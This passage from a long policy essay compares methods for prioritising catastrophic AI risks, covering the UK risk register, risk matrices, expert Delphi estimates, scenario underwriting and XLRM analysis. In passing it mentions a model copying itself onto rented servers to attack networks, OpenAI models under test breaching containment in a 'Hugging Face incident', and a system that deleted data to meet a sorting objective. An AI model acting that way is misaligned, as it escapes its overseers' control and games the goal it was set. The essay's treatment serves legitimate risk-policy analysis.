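| 3 | 1% to 5% | 1 in 500 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 to 1 in 40 |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 18 | 1 in 40 to 1 in 7 |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1 in 18 | Over 1 in 7 |

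A pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, assuming up to half the population falls ill. A cyberattack with the same likelihood score would be about two and a half times as likely as the pandemic in any one year.

### Where AI appears

British officials divide risks into acute and chronic. Acute risks, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, are discrete events that need an emergency response, and officials place these on the matrix. Chronic risks are long-term problems that gradually weaken the economy, security or way of life. Officials class AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

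The UK Government's separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks, including the use and capability of AI. The government judged that probability scoring works less well for such systemic and enduring risks, so it used literature reviews, scenarios and workshops about possible futures. This is a sensible response to deep uncertainty, and it officially concedes that the matrix does not suit every serious risk. But because flooding has a score and AI does not, a minister can't use the analysis to decide whether AI deserves more money than flooding.

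AI affects the acute register indirectly, as a tool that makes familiar kinds of cyberattack worse. Departments must show how chronic risks worsen the acute risks they are responsible for, and according to the UK Government's guide, AI can automate cyberattacks and let less skilled people carry them out. Defence Online reports that the July edition added seven risks, including cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water systems and police systems. Another of the seven is a "digital resilience failure" based on the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed computers worldwide in 2024. Some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

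Loss of control fits poorly into this division between chronic and acute risks. Climate change is classed as chronic, but the floods it worsens have their own acute entries, each with an owner, a scenario and a score. A model that copied itself onto rented servers and began attacking networks would also be a discrete event requiring an emergency response, yet officials have classed AI as a chronic risk.

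In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer for the Cabinet Office, Jarvis (2026) did not say whether it would. The minister replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) keeps its own AI risk register, which does include loss-of-control scenarios. The 2026 edition, published less than five months later, still classed AI as a chronic risk.

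Part of the government tracks loss of control, and DSIT is a reasonable owner because the AI Security Institute is part of it. But a register of AI risks compares those risks only with one another. Unless the classified assessment differs from the public one, nobody has to score loss of control on the same scale as a pandemic or a national power cut. DSIT's officials could rank it first on their own list without changing how the rest of the government allocates its effort.

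### Short horizons and very small probabilities

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) objects that the British assessment shuts out novel risks like those from advanced AI, because it excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any risk that officials put below 1 in 100,000 a year. The two-year limit it cites is out of date for non-malicious risks. The 1 in 100,000 floor is harder to confirm, because the lowest band in the public guide covers everything under 0.2 percent.

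If officials do apply such a floor, they ignore how much harm a risk below it could cause. Suppose a disaster that would kill all 69 million people in Britain had a yearly chance of 1 in 200,000. The expected toll would be about 345 deaths a year, more than enough to justify some planning, but the disaster would not get onto the list.

It is less clear that the floor keeps AI out. In the hypothetical figures used earlier, the yearly chance of losing control ran from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100. The risk would fall below the floor at the low end but score 3 at the high end, the same as risks that departments routinely plan for. Mengesha and colleagues themselves cite forecasts far above the floor. The larger obstacle is that a department has to enter a single likelihood score, and the experts it would ask disagree by more than the scale's full range.

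The criticism of short horizons is older and has wider support. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), repeats a complaint that the assessment neglects risks that emerge over a longer period. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), the astronomer Lord Rees argued that a two-year likelihood is not enough when threats such as engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks are rising each year, and suggested planning perhaps 20 years ahead. The first National Security Risk Assessment, in 2010, did look 20 years ahead and sorted risks into three tiers, according to the UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2*. Wilson and a co-author find that many other countries' assessments also look less than five years ahead, and that they often leave out low-probability risks.

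The short horizon has a decent defence. The UK Government's *UK National Risk Register 2025* (2025) explains that officials can now update a risk whenever the evidence changes, so a danger ten years away will enter the register in time. This works as long as preparation takes less time than the horizon. There may be time to stockpile masks but not to build a regulator. The EU took more than five years to get from its first draft of the AI Act to enforcement powers over the largest models.

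### The influenza scenario

An influenza pandemic ranked highest on the British risk register from 2008 to 2020. When a pandemic did arrive, a coronavirus caused it. Lord Arbuthnot told the House of Lords that officials had expected a coronavirus pandemic to cause up to 100 deaths, and that about 211,000 people had since died. Each extra point of impact on the register's five-point scale then represented ten times the damage, so the estimate was off by more than three points.

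The ranking rightly put a pandemic at the top, but the scenario used to plan for it was flawed. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the response was ineffective because planning for influenza did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. A department can thus give the right risk the highest priority and still prepare for the wrong event. The Cabinet Office accepts that it based the scenario on influenza, and it has since widened its approach to cover all five routes of transmission.

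One case does not show how often the method fails, and the right scenario is easy to name in hindsight. But the people who wrote this scenario had a century of pandemics to learn from, including two outbreaks of deadly coronaviruses since 2002. Anyone writing a reasonable worst case for loss of control will have much less evidence. They will also have to decide which extremes are too unlikely to include, which is itself disputed.

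### Why a matrix can reverse the order of two risks

Even accurate scores can produce a wrong ranking. Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, explained the mathematics in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). In a matrix with one cut-off on each axis, for example, a chance above 1 percent might count as high likelihood and damage above $10 billion as high impact.

| | Chance | Damage | Place on the matrix | Expected harm |
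|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.9% | $900 billion | Low likelihood, high impact | $8.1 billion |
| Risk B | 1.1% | $11 billion | High likelihood, high impact | $0.12 billion |

Risk B rates high on both likelihood and impact, so it ranks first. Risk A ranks below Risk B because it just misses the cut-off for high likelihood, although its expected harm is 67 times as large. An official who works down the list will therefore deal with the wrong risk first.

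Moving the cut-offs would correct the ranking of this pair but misrank another. Risks with the same expected harm lie along a curve, because halving the chance and doubling the damage leaves the product unchanged. The cells of a matrix are rectangles, so a cell that the curve passes through holds some risks above that level of harm and some below it. Adding more cells shrinks the errors but does not remove them. The middle likelihood bands on the British matrix each span a factor of five. If each point on the impact scale still represents a factor of ten, as it did in 2021, two risks in the same square can differ almost fiftyfold in expected harm.

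The matrix is worse at its edges. The lowest likelihood band has no stated lower limit. The highest impact score has no upper limit, so the scale doesn't distinguish between harms in roughly the range of the worst AI risks. An event that killed a hundred thousand people and one that killed everybody would both score 5.

Cox's harshest result is that a risk matrix can do worse than random choice when the likely risks are mild and the severe ones are unlikely. Suppose that chance and damage, each on a scale from 0 to 1, always add up to 0.75, and that the matrix splits both scales at 0.5. A risk with a chance of 0.4 and damage of 0.35 is low on both scales, so it goes to the bottom of the ranking, with an expected harm of 0.14. A risk with a chance of 0.6 and damage of 0.15 ranks higher because its chance is high, but its expected harm is only 0.09. The matrix reverses every such pair in the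 group, so an official would do better choosing at random. Cox called a matrix of this kind worse than useless. Catastrophic AI risks probably follow a similar pattern, since cyberattacks are common and mostly limited in damage, while loss of control may be very unlikely but would be far more destructive.

A regulator with good estimates can avoid the problem by multiplying likelihood by impact instead of using a matrix. For loss of control, multiplying gives the very wide range shown in the earlier table, which a single square on a matrix hides. The classified British assessment at least describes the uncertainty behind each score, according to the House of Lords committee. Publishing a range for each risk would be an easy improvement.

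British officials also do not set budgets directly from the matrix. They prepare for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services, and use a separate National Capabilities Assessment to test whether the government could respond. Cox's criticism applies most strongly to an office that sets its spending priorities by where risks fall in the matrix.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

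American homeland security analysts often split likelihood into threat, the chance that someone attempts an attack, and vulnerability, the chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplying these by consequence, the harm that a successful attack causes, gives the expected harm. For example, if a power company has a 10 percent chance of being attacked this year, the attack has a 20 percent chance of succeeding, and success would cause $5 billion of damage, the expected harm is $100 million.

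Dividing risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence has an advantage over a single likelihood score because each part needs a different remedy. Police and intelligence agencies reduce threat, engineers reduce vulnerability, and emergency services reduce consequence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses this formula as its working model for AI, and examines AI as a source of threat in terms of capability, intent and control.

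But an AI system may be both a threat and a vulnerability. Suppose that AI tools double the chance of an attack on the power company to 20 percent. The company has also installed an AI agent to run its network. Attackers can hijack the agent, which raises an attack's chance of success to 30 percent. The expected harm rises from $100 million to $300 million. An analyst who counted AI only as a threat would get $200 million, and one who counted it only as a vulnerability would get $150 million. If the company also used AI to find and fix its security holes, cutting an attack's chance of success to 10 percent, the expected harm would fall back to $100 million.

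The formula is even harder to apply to loss of control, which can happen without an outside attacker. In the Hugging Face incident, the intruders were the OpenAI models being tested. An analyst could count the models' hacking skill as part of the threat or as a weakness in OpenAI's containment. The formula has no rule for choosing between the two, and using both risks counting the same fact twice.

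The probabilities are no easier to estimate in the United States than in Britain. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) notes that 50 to 100 years of river records can support only a very uncertain estimate of a 1,000-year flood. Hydrologists can extend the record with traces of older floods and data from neighbouring rivers, but analysts of catastrophic AI risks have no older record to look for.

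Congress tried to look beyond short time horizons with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which requires the Department of Homeland Security to obtain expert assessments of global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), written under the act, covers AI alongside pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes. The British public register does not put AI on the same list as the other catastrophes.

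The risks on the list cannot all be estimated in the same way, however. Geologists can date past eruptions and astronomers can count asteroids, but the risk from AI depends on what developers build and how people use it. RAND treated AI partly as something that could make the other catastrophes more likely. Ranking it as a separate item would therefore miss some of its effect, and adding its contribution to the other items would count some of the harm twice. The assessment carries a notice that its results do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy. Congress required an assessment, but officials still have to decide how much to spend in response.

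### Urgency in place of likelihood

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) sorts risk situations on a grid by urgency and potential consequences, without requiring an estimate of likelihood. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, published it in November 2026. Its three lead authors worked with contributors from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei and from the British Standards Institution. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how little time there is to intervene. Consequences depend on how far the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it.

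| Urgency | Potential consequences | Priority response |
|---|---|---|
| High | Fairly localised | Respond quickly and contain the harm |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Test before deployment, and keep the means to take over, roll back or shut down |
| Lower | Widespread, building up gradually | Monitor over the long term and adjust how people use AI |
| Lower | Localised and easy to correct | Manage routinely and review periodically |

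This grid is more useful to a regulator than a ranked list because each cell calls for a particular kind of action. Voice-cloning fraud needs fast reporting between platforms, while the slow effects of AI on school-leavers' jobs need years of data. Ranking one above the other would not help anyone dealing with either. The grid also lets officials act on a catastrophic risk without first agreeing on its probability.

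Rating a risk's urgency still requires judgement. Qiao and colleagues set no numerical thresholds, so two offices could put the same risk in different cells and both be following the method. Present harm counts towards urgency, which favours risks with a record of incidents. The report cites an OECD count of media-reported AI incidents and hazards that rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025, but cautions that more reports do not necessarily mean more incidents. Catastrophic risks have few incidents, so they can count as urgent only because the time to intervene may be short, which nobody can observe in advance.

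If officials leave out likelihood, they also need another way to decide which futures to take seriously, because almost any technology could have widespread and irreversible consequences in some imaginable future. In practice they will rely on an informal sense of what is plausible, which is a likelihood estimate without a number that anyone could challenge.

The grid also has no rule for dividing a budget. Of the three hypothetical risks compared earlier, the engineered pandemic and loss of control would probably fall in the same cell because both call for testing before deployment, and a large enough cyberattack would join them. An evaluation team that can examine only one of these risks this quarter would struggle to choose without asking someone how likely each one is.

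## What expert estimates can and cannot tell an allocator

An allocator who needs to know how likely a catastrophe is can ask the people who study AI risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries this question and had them rate 24 AI risks. The study ran three rounds from September to November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

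For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to democracy and loss of privacy. The ranges for physical and financial harm were as follows:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
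| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

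Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 percent and all 24 stayed above 5 percent. These are averages across the experts who rated each risk.

### Which risks fall most with mitigation

The gap between the two scenarios is the study's closest indication of how far effort would reduce each risk. The table below gives the chance of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity, and for two others. The figures for environmental harm under business as usual and for false information with mitigations come from the trade publication PPC Land.

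| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4 | 12% | About 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5 | 12% | About 45% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8 | 11% | About 40% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6 | 7% | About 60% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1 | 7% | About 45% |
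| AI misalignment | About 17% | | 9% | About 45% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | | 12% | About 30% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether people or AI systems use them. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead. "Misalignment" means AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, and is the category closest to loss of control.

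Mitigation lowers the estimates most for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, by about ten percentage points each. The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks falls by nine points and the estimate for misalignment by eight. Competitive dynamics and environmental harm start at almost the same level, so a ranking by level alone would treat them as equals, even though mitigation lowers the estimate for competitive dynamics by twice as much.

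Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the larger falls. The experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, mitigation may already be under way, or higher starting figures may have further to fall. Measuring each fall as a share of its starting figure roughly corrects for the third. By that measure, most risks in the table fall by 40 to 45 percent, and only competitive dynamics and environmental harm stand out.

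These estimates do not yet give the value of a unit of effort. The study did not estimate what the mitigations would cost and deliberately described them only briefly, so one expert may have pictured a few voluntary standards and another a licensing system. The scenario also assumes that governments and companies all act. This assumption matters most for competitive dynamics, because a race slows only if most participants slow down, and a single regulator cannot bring that about by spending more of its own budget.

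California's SB 53 and the AI Office's enforcement powers have also taken effect since the experts answered, moving the world away from the first scenario. Some of the fall may already have happened, and if so, the next round of effort would achieve less than the table suggests.

### What the average severity hides

The study's headline ranking uses average severity. The researchers number the severity levels from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), multiply each number by the probability of that level and add up the results. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk with a 20 percent chance of negligible harm, 30 percent of minor, 30 percent of substantial, 15 percent of severe and 5 percent of catastrophic harm scores 2.55.

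The levels are not evenly spaced, so risks with very different expected costs can get the same score. A risk that is certain to do substantial harm scores 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm. The first costs at most $100 million, while the second has an expected cost of at least $50 billion, at least 500 times as much. Risk matrices misrank risks for the same reason, and the problem affects the study's top five. False information makes the list with a 12.8 percent chance of catastrophe, but environmental harm does not, despite a 17 percent chance.

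The average scores of the top five are also very close, ranging from 3.44 to 3.49. An allocator concerned with catastrophes should instead use the chance of the top level, which the study also reports. Even then, the intervals overlap so much that the order within the top five is mostly noise.

Those intervals show roughly how far the average might move with a different sample of similar experts, not how much the experts disagreed, which can be far more. Suppose nine of ten experts give a risk a 1 percent chance and the tenth gives it 91 percent. The average is 10 percent, the same as if all ten had said 10 percent, but an official would want to treat the two cases differently. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about severity at the catastrophic end, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

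### Testing the study

Everyone on the panel chose to work on AI risk and then chose to answer a long survey about it. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part. Others joined through outreach and a public self-nomination form. About 79 percent of the panel were from Europe or North America, and only nine experts said they worked at a frontier AI company. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did.

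The experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, so comparing two risks partly means comparing two groups of people. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. A specialist in AI-designed weapons, for example, probably worries more about them than the average panellist does.

One question avoided this problem by asking everybody to pick, from the 24 risks, up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, picked by 26.8 percent of the panel, and power centralisation second, picked by 23.5 percent. Both also rank high on severity, which is somewhat reassuring. But overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern and only twentieth for severity, and nearly three-quarters of the panel didn't pick even the most popular risk.

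Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds. That is a respectable rate for a long survey, though dropout would bias the results if the less worried experts were more likely to quit. Later rounds opened with people's earlier answers already filled in, which saved time but also made it easy to leave a first guess unchanged.

#### Overlapping categories

The 24 categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* quotes the study's co-author Peter Slattery, who describes competitive dynamics as a risk "that creates other risks". A budget that gave each category its own share could therefore fund work on the same danger three times.

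The figures also can't be added up, because the risks overlap. Eighteen unrelated risks with a 10 percent chance each would give about an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. If all 18 described the same event under different names, the chance would be 10 percent. The study did not examine which case is closer to the truth, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the estimates into one figure.

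#### What counts as a catastrophe

The cut-offs for the top level represent very different amounts of harm. American regulators usually value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so a million deaths would count as over $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial cut-off. MIT FutureTech told the experts to rate a risk with several possible harms by whichever harm reached the highest level. A 17 percent chance of catastrophe may therefore refer mostly to financial losses for one risk and mostly to deaths for another. The researchers also wonder whether a permanent authoritarian regime is closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

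The question also did not require the harm to come from a single incident, which California's law does require. Thousands of small frauds could presumably add up to $100 billion over five years. This helps explain why so many risks reached 10 percent, while forecasting tournaments that asked about far deadlier events got answers between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for 2030. The financial scale also has a gap, because severe harm stops at $10 billion and catastrophic harm starts at $100 billion. The researchers raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

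#### The 10 percent line

Saeri and colleagues call 10 percent a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across it. They also describe the averages as summaries of belief, which may not match how often such events really happen. Yet they say that many risk frameworks, including those for dams, would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Dam engineers set their limits for estimates based on flood records and inspections. Applying the same limits to a survey average treats it as a reliable estimate of frequency, which Saeri and colleagues do not claim it is.

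A 10 percent cutoff for priority would also distort a budget. With mitigations, the estimate is 11 percent for inequality and unemployment and 9 percent for misalignment, so an agency using the cutoff would fund the first but not the second because of a two-point difference. For comparison, the intervals for the five leading risks under business as usual are 9 to 13 points wide.

### Who is exposed and who should act

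The panel agreed more about who is vulnerable to the risks and who is responsible for addressing them than about how probable the risks are. It rated seven groups, from developers to the public, on vulnerability and responsibility for each risk. It rated AI users and people affected by AI decisions as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. It assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. Among economic sectors, it considered information, finance and national security the most exposed.

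The public commonly bears risks that engineers and regulators are supposed to control, as with aircraft. Saeri and colleagues argue that other industries address this separation between who bears a risk and who controls it with mandatory standards, liability and enforcement, which are weak or missing for AI. A developer that slows down to make its model safer bears the full burden of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people. This is a reason for an allocator to spend effort on developers even when the harm will appear in banks or hospitals.

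One dissenting expert on the panel compared a general-purpose model to a knife, and argued that holding the maker responsible for every crime would only produce blunt knives. Saeri and colleagues think that more evidence could settle disputes about who is vulnerable, but that disputes about responsibility are mostly about values. A regulator should not expect another survey to resolve the disputes about responsibility.

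Each responsibility score also combines whether a group ought to act, whether it has the skills and resources to act, and whether it helps to cause the harm. Companies that supply computing power and data scored comparatively low, but this may mean only that the experts did not blame them. The low scores do not show that a rule aimed at cloud companies would fail, and what a body can control has to be assessed separately.

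### Whether such probabilities belong in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Tokson (2024) opposes their view in the Lawfare essay *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* and reports two of their main claims. They hold that extinction through AI is so unlike anything in the past that past events can't be used to estimate its probability, and that the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

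People trust weather forecasters because anyone can check whether it rained on about 70 percent of the days when they gave a 70 percent chance of rain. Nobody has a record like that for forecasts of human extinction, so an official has no way to tell a well-judged estimate of 5 percent from a badly judged one.

Tokson, a law professor, replies that governments have long acted on risks they could not measure precisely, including climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. This seems right, though incomplete. An agency that waited for exact figures would never act on a new danger, and waiting would also rest on a guess about the risk.

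Tokson also thinks that people can estimate the chance of extinction by splitting it into parts with some history behind them:

1. Developers build AI that is more capable than people. Here the guide is AI's progress in games, tests and other narrow fields.
2. That AI acts against human interests. Existing systems have done so on a small scale, such as one that was trained to sort data quickly and deleted it all.
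3. Humanity does not survive. Invasive species have wiped out native ones, and other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since people came to dominate the planet.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives the chance of extinction, provided that each one assumes the earlier steps have happened. But multiplying also compounds disagreements about each step. Estimates of 50, 10 and 2 percent give a 0.1 percent chance of extinction, while 90, 50 and 40 percent give 18 percent, which is 180 times as high. Neither set of guesses is absurd. The choice of historical comparison matters too, because a sceptic could replace invasive species with the many technologies that people feared and learned to manage.

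Splitting up the estimate is still worthwhile because it shows where the two sides disagree. If they agree on the first two steps but are far apart on the third, they can stop arguing about the pace of AI progress.

Tokson's reply is convincing on whether a government may act against an uncertain danger, but it helps much less in deciding how much to spend on that danger rather than another. Tokson recommends choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome, but a regulator facing both an engineered pandemic and loss of control must divide one budget between two dangers whose worst cases are both terrible. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 180 is close to useless for dividing that budget, which is a large part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

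Some of this criticism does not apply to the Delphi estimates, because they stop at 2030. Even then, whether a catastrophe has happened would not prove a 12 percent estimate right or wrong. But the experts also gave probabilities for substantial and severe harm, which should happen more often. Researchers could compare those probabilities with what happens to find out which experts judged well, and give them more weight next time.

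### Writing the scenario before estimating the loss

The Delphi panel had to put numbers on broad labels such as "power centralisation", and each expert could imagine a different route to disaster. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose writing out a disaster scenario before estimating its probability. They think the deepest problem is that analysts have not yet imagined many of the events that could happen, and so cannot assign them probabilities. They also warn of the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst past event is the worst possible.

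They take as their model an exercise that the US Treasury already runs for the federal terrorism insurance guarantee whose cost RAND analysed. The Treasury sends insurers a detailed description of a hypothetical attack. In one, a car bomb goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning and scatters radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about 10 kilometres to the north-east. Insurers then work out what they would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

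Carpenter and colleagues want to do the same for AI, repeatedly and with probabilities added. Nobody has adopted the full process. It would work like this:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, a non-profit or an insurer, writes a detailed scenario.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost.
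3. The underwriters also update their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the results, publishes them with the scenario, and starts on the next one.

The calculation applies the expected-harm rule to each scenario separately. Suppose the underwriters give a cyberattack on hospitals a yearly chance of 1 in 200 and a cost of $20 billion, for an expected loss of $100 million a year. They give the release of an engineered virus a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 and a cost of $1 trillion, for an expected loss of $200 million a year. Together, the two scenarios add $300 million a year to the estimate. An analyst who looked only at past losses would miss all of it, because neither event has happened. If the analyst had a one in four chance of thinking of each scenario, the estimate would still be $225 million a year too low on average.

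One of the better ideas in the proposal is to keep the writers separate from the underwriters, because people who have spent a month on a frightening story are poorly placed to judge how likely it is. Underwriters can also reduce fear by giving an implausible story a low probability.

Scenarios are most useful to an allocator when they include points where someone could have prevented the disaster. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to choose a toxic chemical, makes it in a laboratory and leaves it in subway cars. A refusal by the AI system or a locked laboratory would have stopped the attack. Suppose the underwriters put the chance of this scenario at 1 in 1,000 a year and the loss at $10 billion, which gives an expected loss of $10 million a year. If stricter laboratory access would halve the chance, it is worth about $5 million a year, or less if the terrorist could easily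 find another laboratory. The Delphi study can't provide a figure like this because its questions didn't cover particular measures.

Detail makes a scenario useful but its probability hard to use, because the chance of a bomb at that corner in Atlanta, at that hour, is practically zero. The Treasury avoids this problem by asking only about losses. To estimate frequency as well, underwriters would have to treat the scenario as one example of a wider class, such as radioactive attacks on large American cities, and the total would depend on how they defined the classes. If two scenarios described versions of the same attack, the agency would count it twice.

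Nobody can check the underwriters' answers against a real event. Carpenter and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the errors are as likely to be too high as too low, so they make the estimate less precise without biasing it. That assumption is generous, because underwriters who share a mistaken belief about how AI systems behave will all err in the same direction, and further rounds will not correct the error. The process also leaves out events that nobody has imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues concede that a long list of scenarios could make analysts overconfident about events that are not on it.

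### Reporting more than one number

Experts can also express uncertainty by giving a range instead of a single probability, and stating separately how good the evidence behind it is. Similarly, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rates its confidence in a finding by the quality of the evidence and the level of agreement, and generally attaches a numerical likelihood only when that confidence is high.

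For the hypothetical risks compared earlier, an adviser might report the range for the cyberattack with moderate confidence and the range for loss of control with very low confidence. A single best guess of 1 in 10,000 for loss of control would hide that the experts' estimates span four orders of magnitude.

Ranges of expert estimates show which funding choices depend on the disputed numbers, though they do not determine a budget. If one programme removes more expected harm than another at every point in both ranges, the allocator can fund it first without waiting for the experts to agree. If the order changes within the ranges, the estimates do not settle which to fund first, and officials who cite the experts' average to justify the budget are relying on their own judgement.

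## Separating what a regulator can control from what it cannot

A regulator that cannot get a usable probability from experts can still ask which parts of a problem it can change. A factor that affects the outcome is controllable if the regulator can change it with the powers and time it has, and uncontrollable otherwise. Under this triage rule, the regulator puts its effort into the controllable factors and plans around the uncontrollable ones.

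The rule is attractive because people whose estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differ by a factor of ten thousand may still agree about what an agency has the power to do. It also saves effort on forecasting, since an agency that would screen orders for synthetic DNA whether or not a new AI model comes out next year can start without forecasting the release date.

### The XLRM scheme

The clearest formal version of the rule is XLRM, which Lempert and colleagues set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, the RAND study that also defined deep uncertainty. They applied it to global environmental sustainability. The letters stand for four lists that analysts draw up before comparing any policies:

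- X, exogenous uncertainties: factors outside the decision-maker's control that could affect the outcome.
- L, levers: the actions the decision-maker could take.
- R, relationships: how the levers and the outside factors combine to produce outcomes, often written as a computer model.
- M, measures: the standards by which the people involved judge the outcomes, such as deaths or cost.

Analysts then try each lever under many combinations of the outside factors and look for the combinations in which it fails.

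In RAND's study of terrorism insurance, renewing the federal guarantee was the lever, the cost to taxpayers was one measure, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would later cover was an outside factor. That share was an outside factor because the members who voted in 2007 could not bind the Congress that would sit after an attack, so the later decision was an uncertainty for them.

Control is also different from predictability. A health ministry cannot stop the population from ageing, but it can predict ageing well enough to plan for one future. Conversely, an AI regulator may have full power to make developers test their models for deception but not know whether the tests work. In XLRM that doubt belongs under R, and sorting factors by control does not reduce it. The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to "focus on what can be shaped rather than what can be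 perfectly predicted". This is good advice for choosing where to start, but a regulator still has to find out whether its levers work.

IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, uses this distinction. Its glossary defines *exogenous drivers* as those that might affect a decision's outcome but "are not amenable to influence" by the people deciding. According to the definition, such drivers typically operate over larger areas than the decision does. Similarly, the factors that most national AI regulators cannot control are largely international.

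Analysts have made little use of the full scheme for AI. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, says its author had not yet seen any computer modelling of this kind in the field. A regulator can still draw up the four lists on paper in an afternoon, and doing so separates most of what it can control from what it cannot. Without a model, though, it has to judge for itself how the factors interact.

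### Modifiable and circumstantial risk factors

Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI*, proposed a version of this distinction for people who build or buy AI systems. They wrote it at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. A project team answers a questionnaire, and some answers flag risk factors, which are conditions associated with a higher chance of harm. "Modifiable" factors come from the team's own work in producing and using the system, while "circumstantial" factors come from the surrounding technical, legal, historical or political conditions, which the team controls less.

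A circumstantial factor can still get a high priority, because the questionnaire separately grades each factor as moderate, major or prohibitive. For example, Leslie and colleagues identify a major circumstantial risk factor when a team plans to use its system in a sector where vulnerable people could suffer disproportionately. The team cannot change who depends on the service, so the questionnaire directs it to concentrate on fairness and discrimination when it assesses the system. Using an uncontrollable factor to decide which controllable ones deserve the most work is better than ignoring it.

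The risk score does not include control. It is the sum of up to 4 points for the gravity of a harm, up to 2 for the number of people affected, and up to 4 for likelihood. A catastrophic harm to more than a million people that the team considers unlikely scores 7 (4 + 2 + 1), which counts as high risk. The team must then consult experts and the people affected on whether the harm really is unlikely. A minor harm to the same number of people also scores 7 if it is very likely (1 + 2 + 4). The score has the same weakness as a risk matrix, but because it excludes control, a team cannot lower a grave harm's score by saying the harm is someone else's fault.

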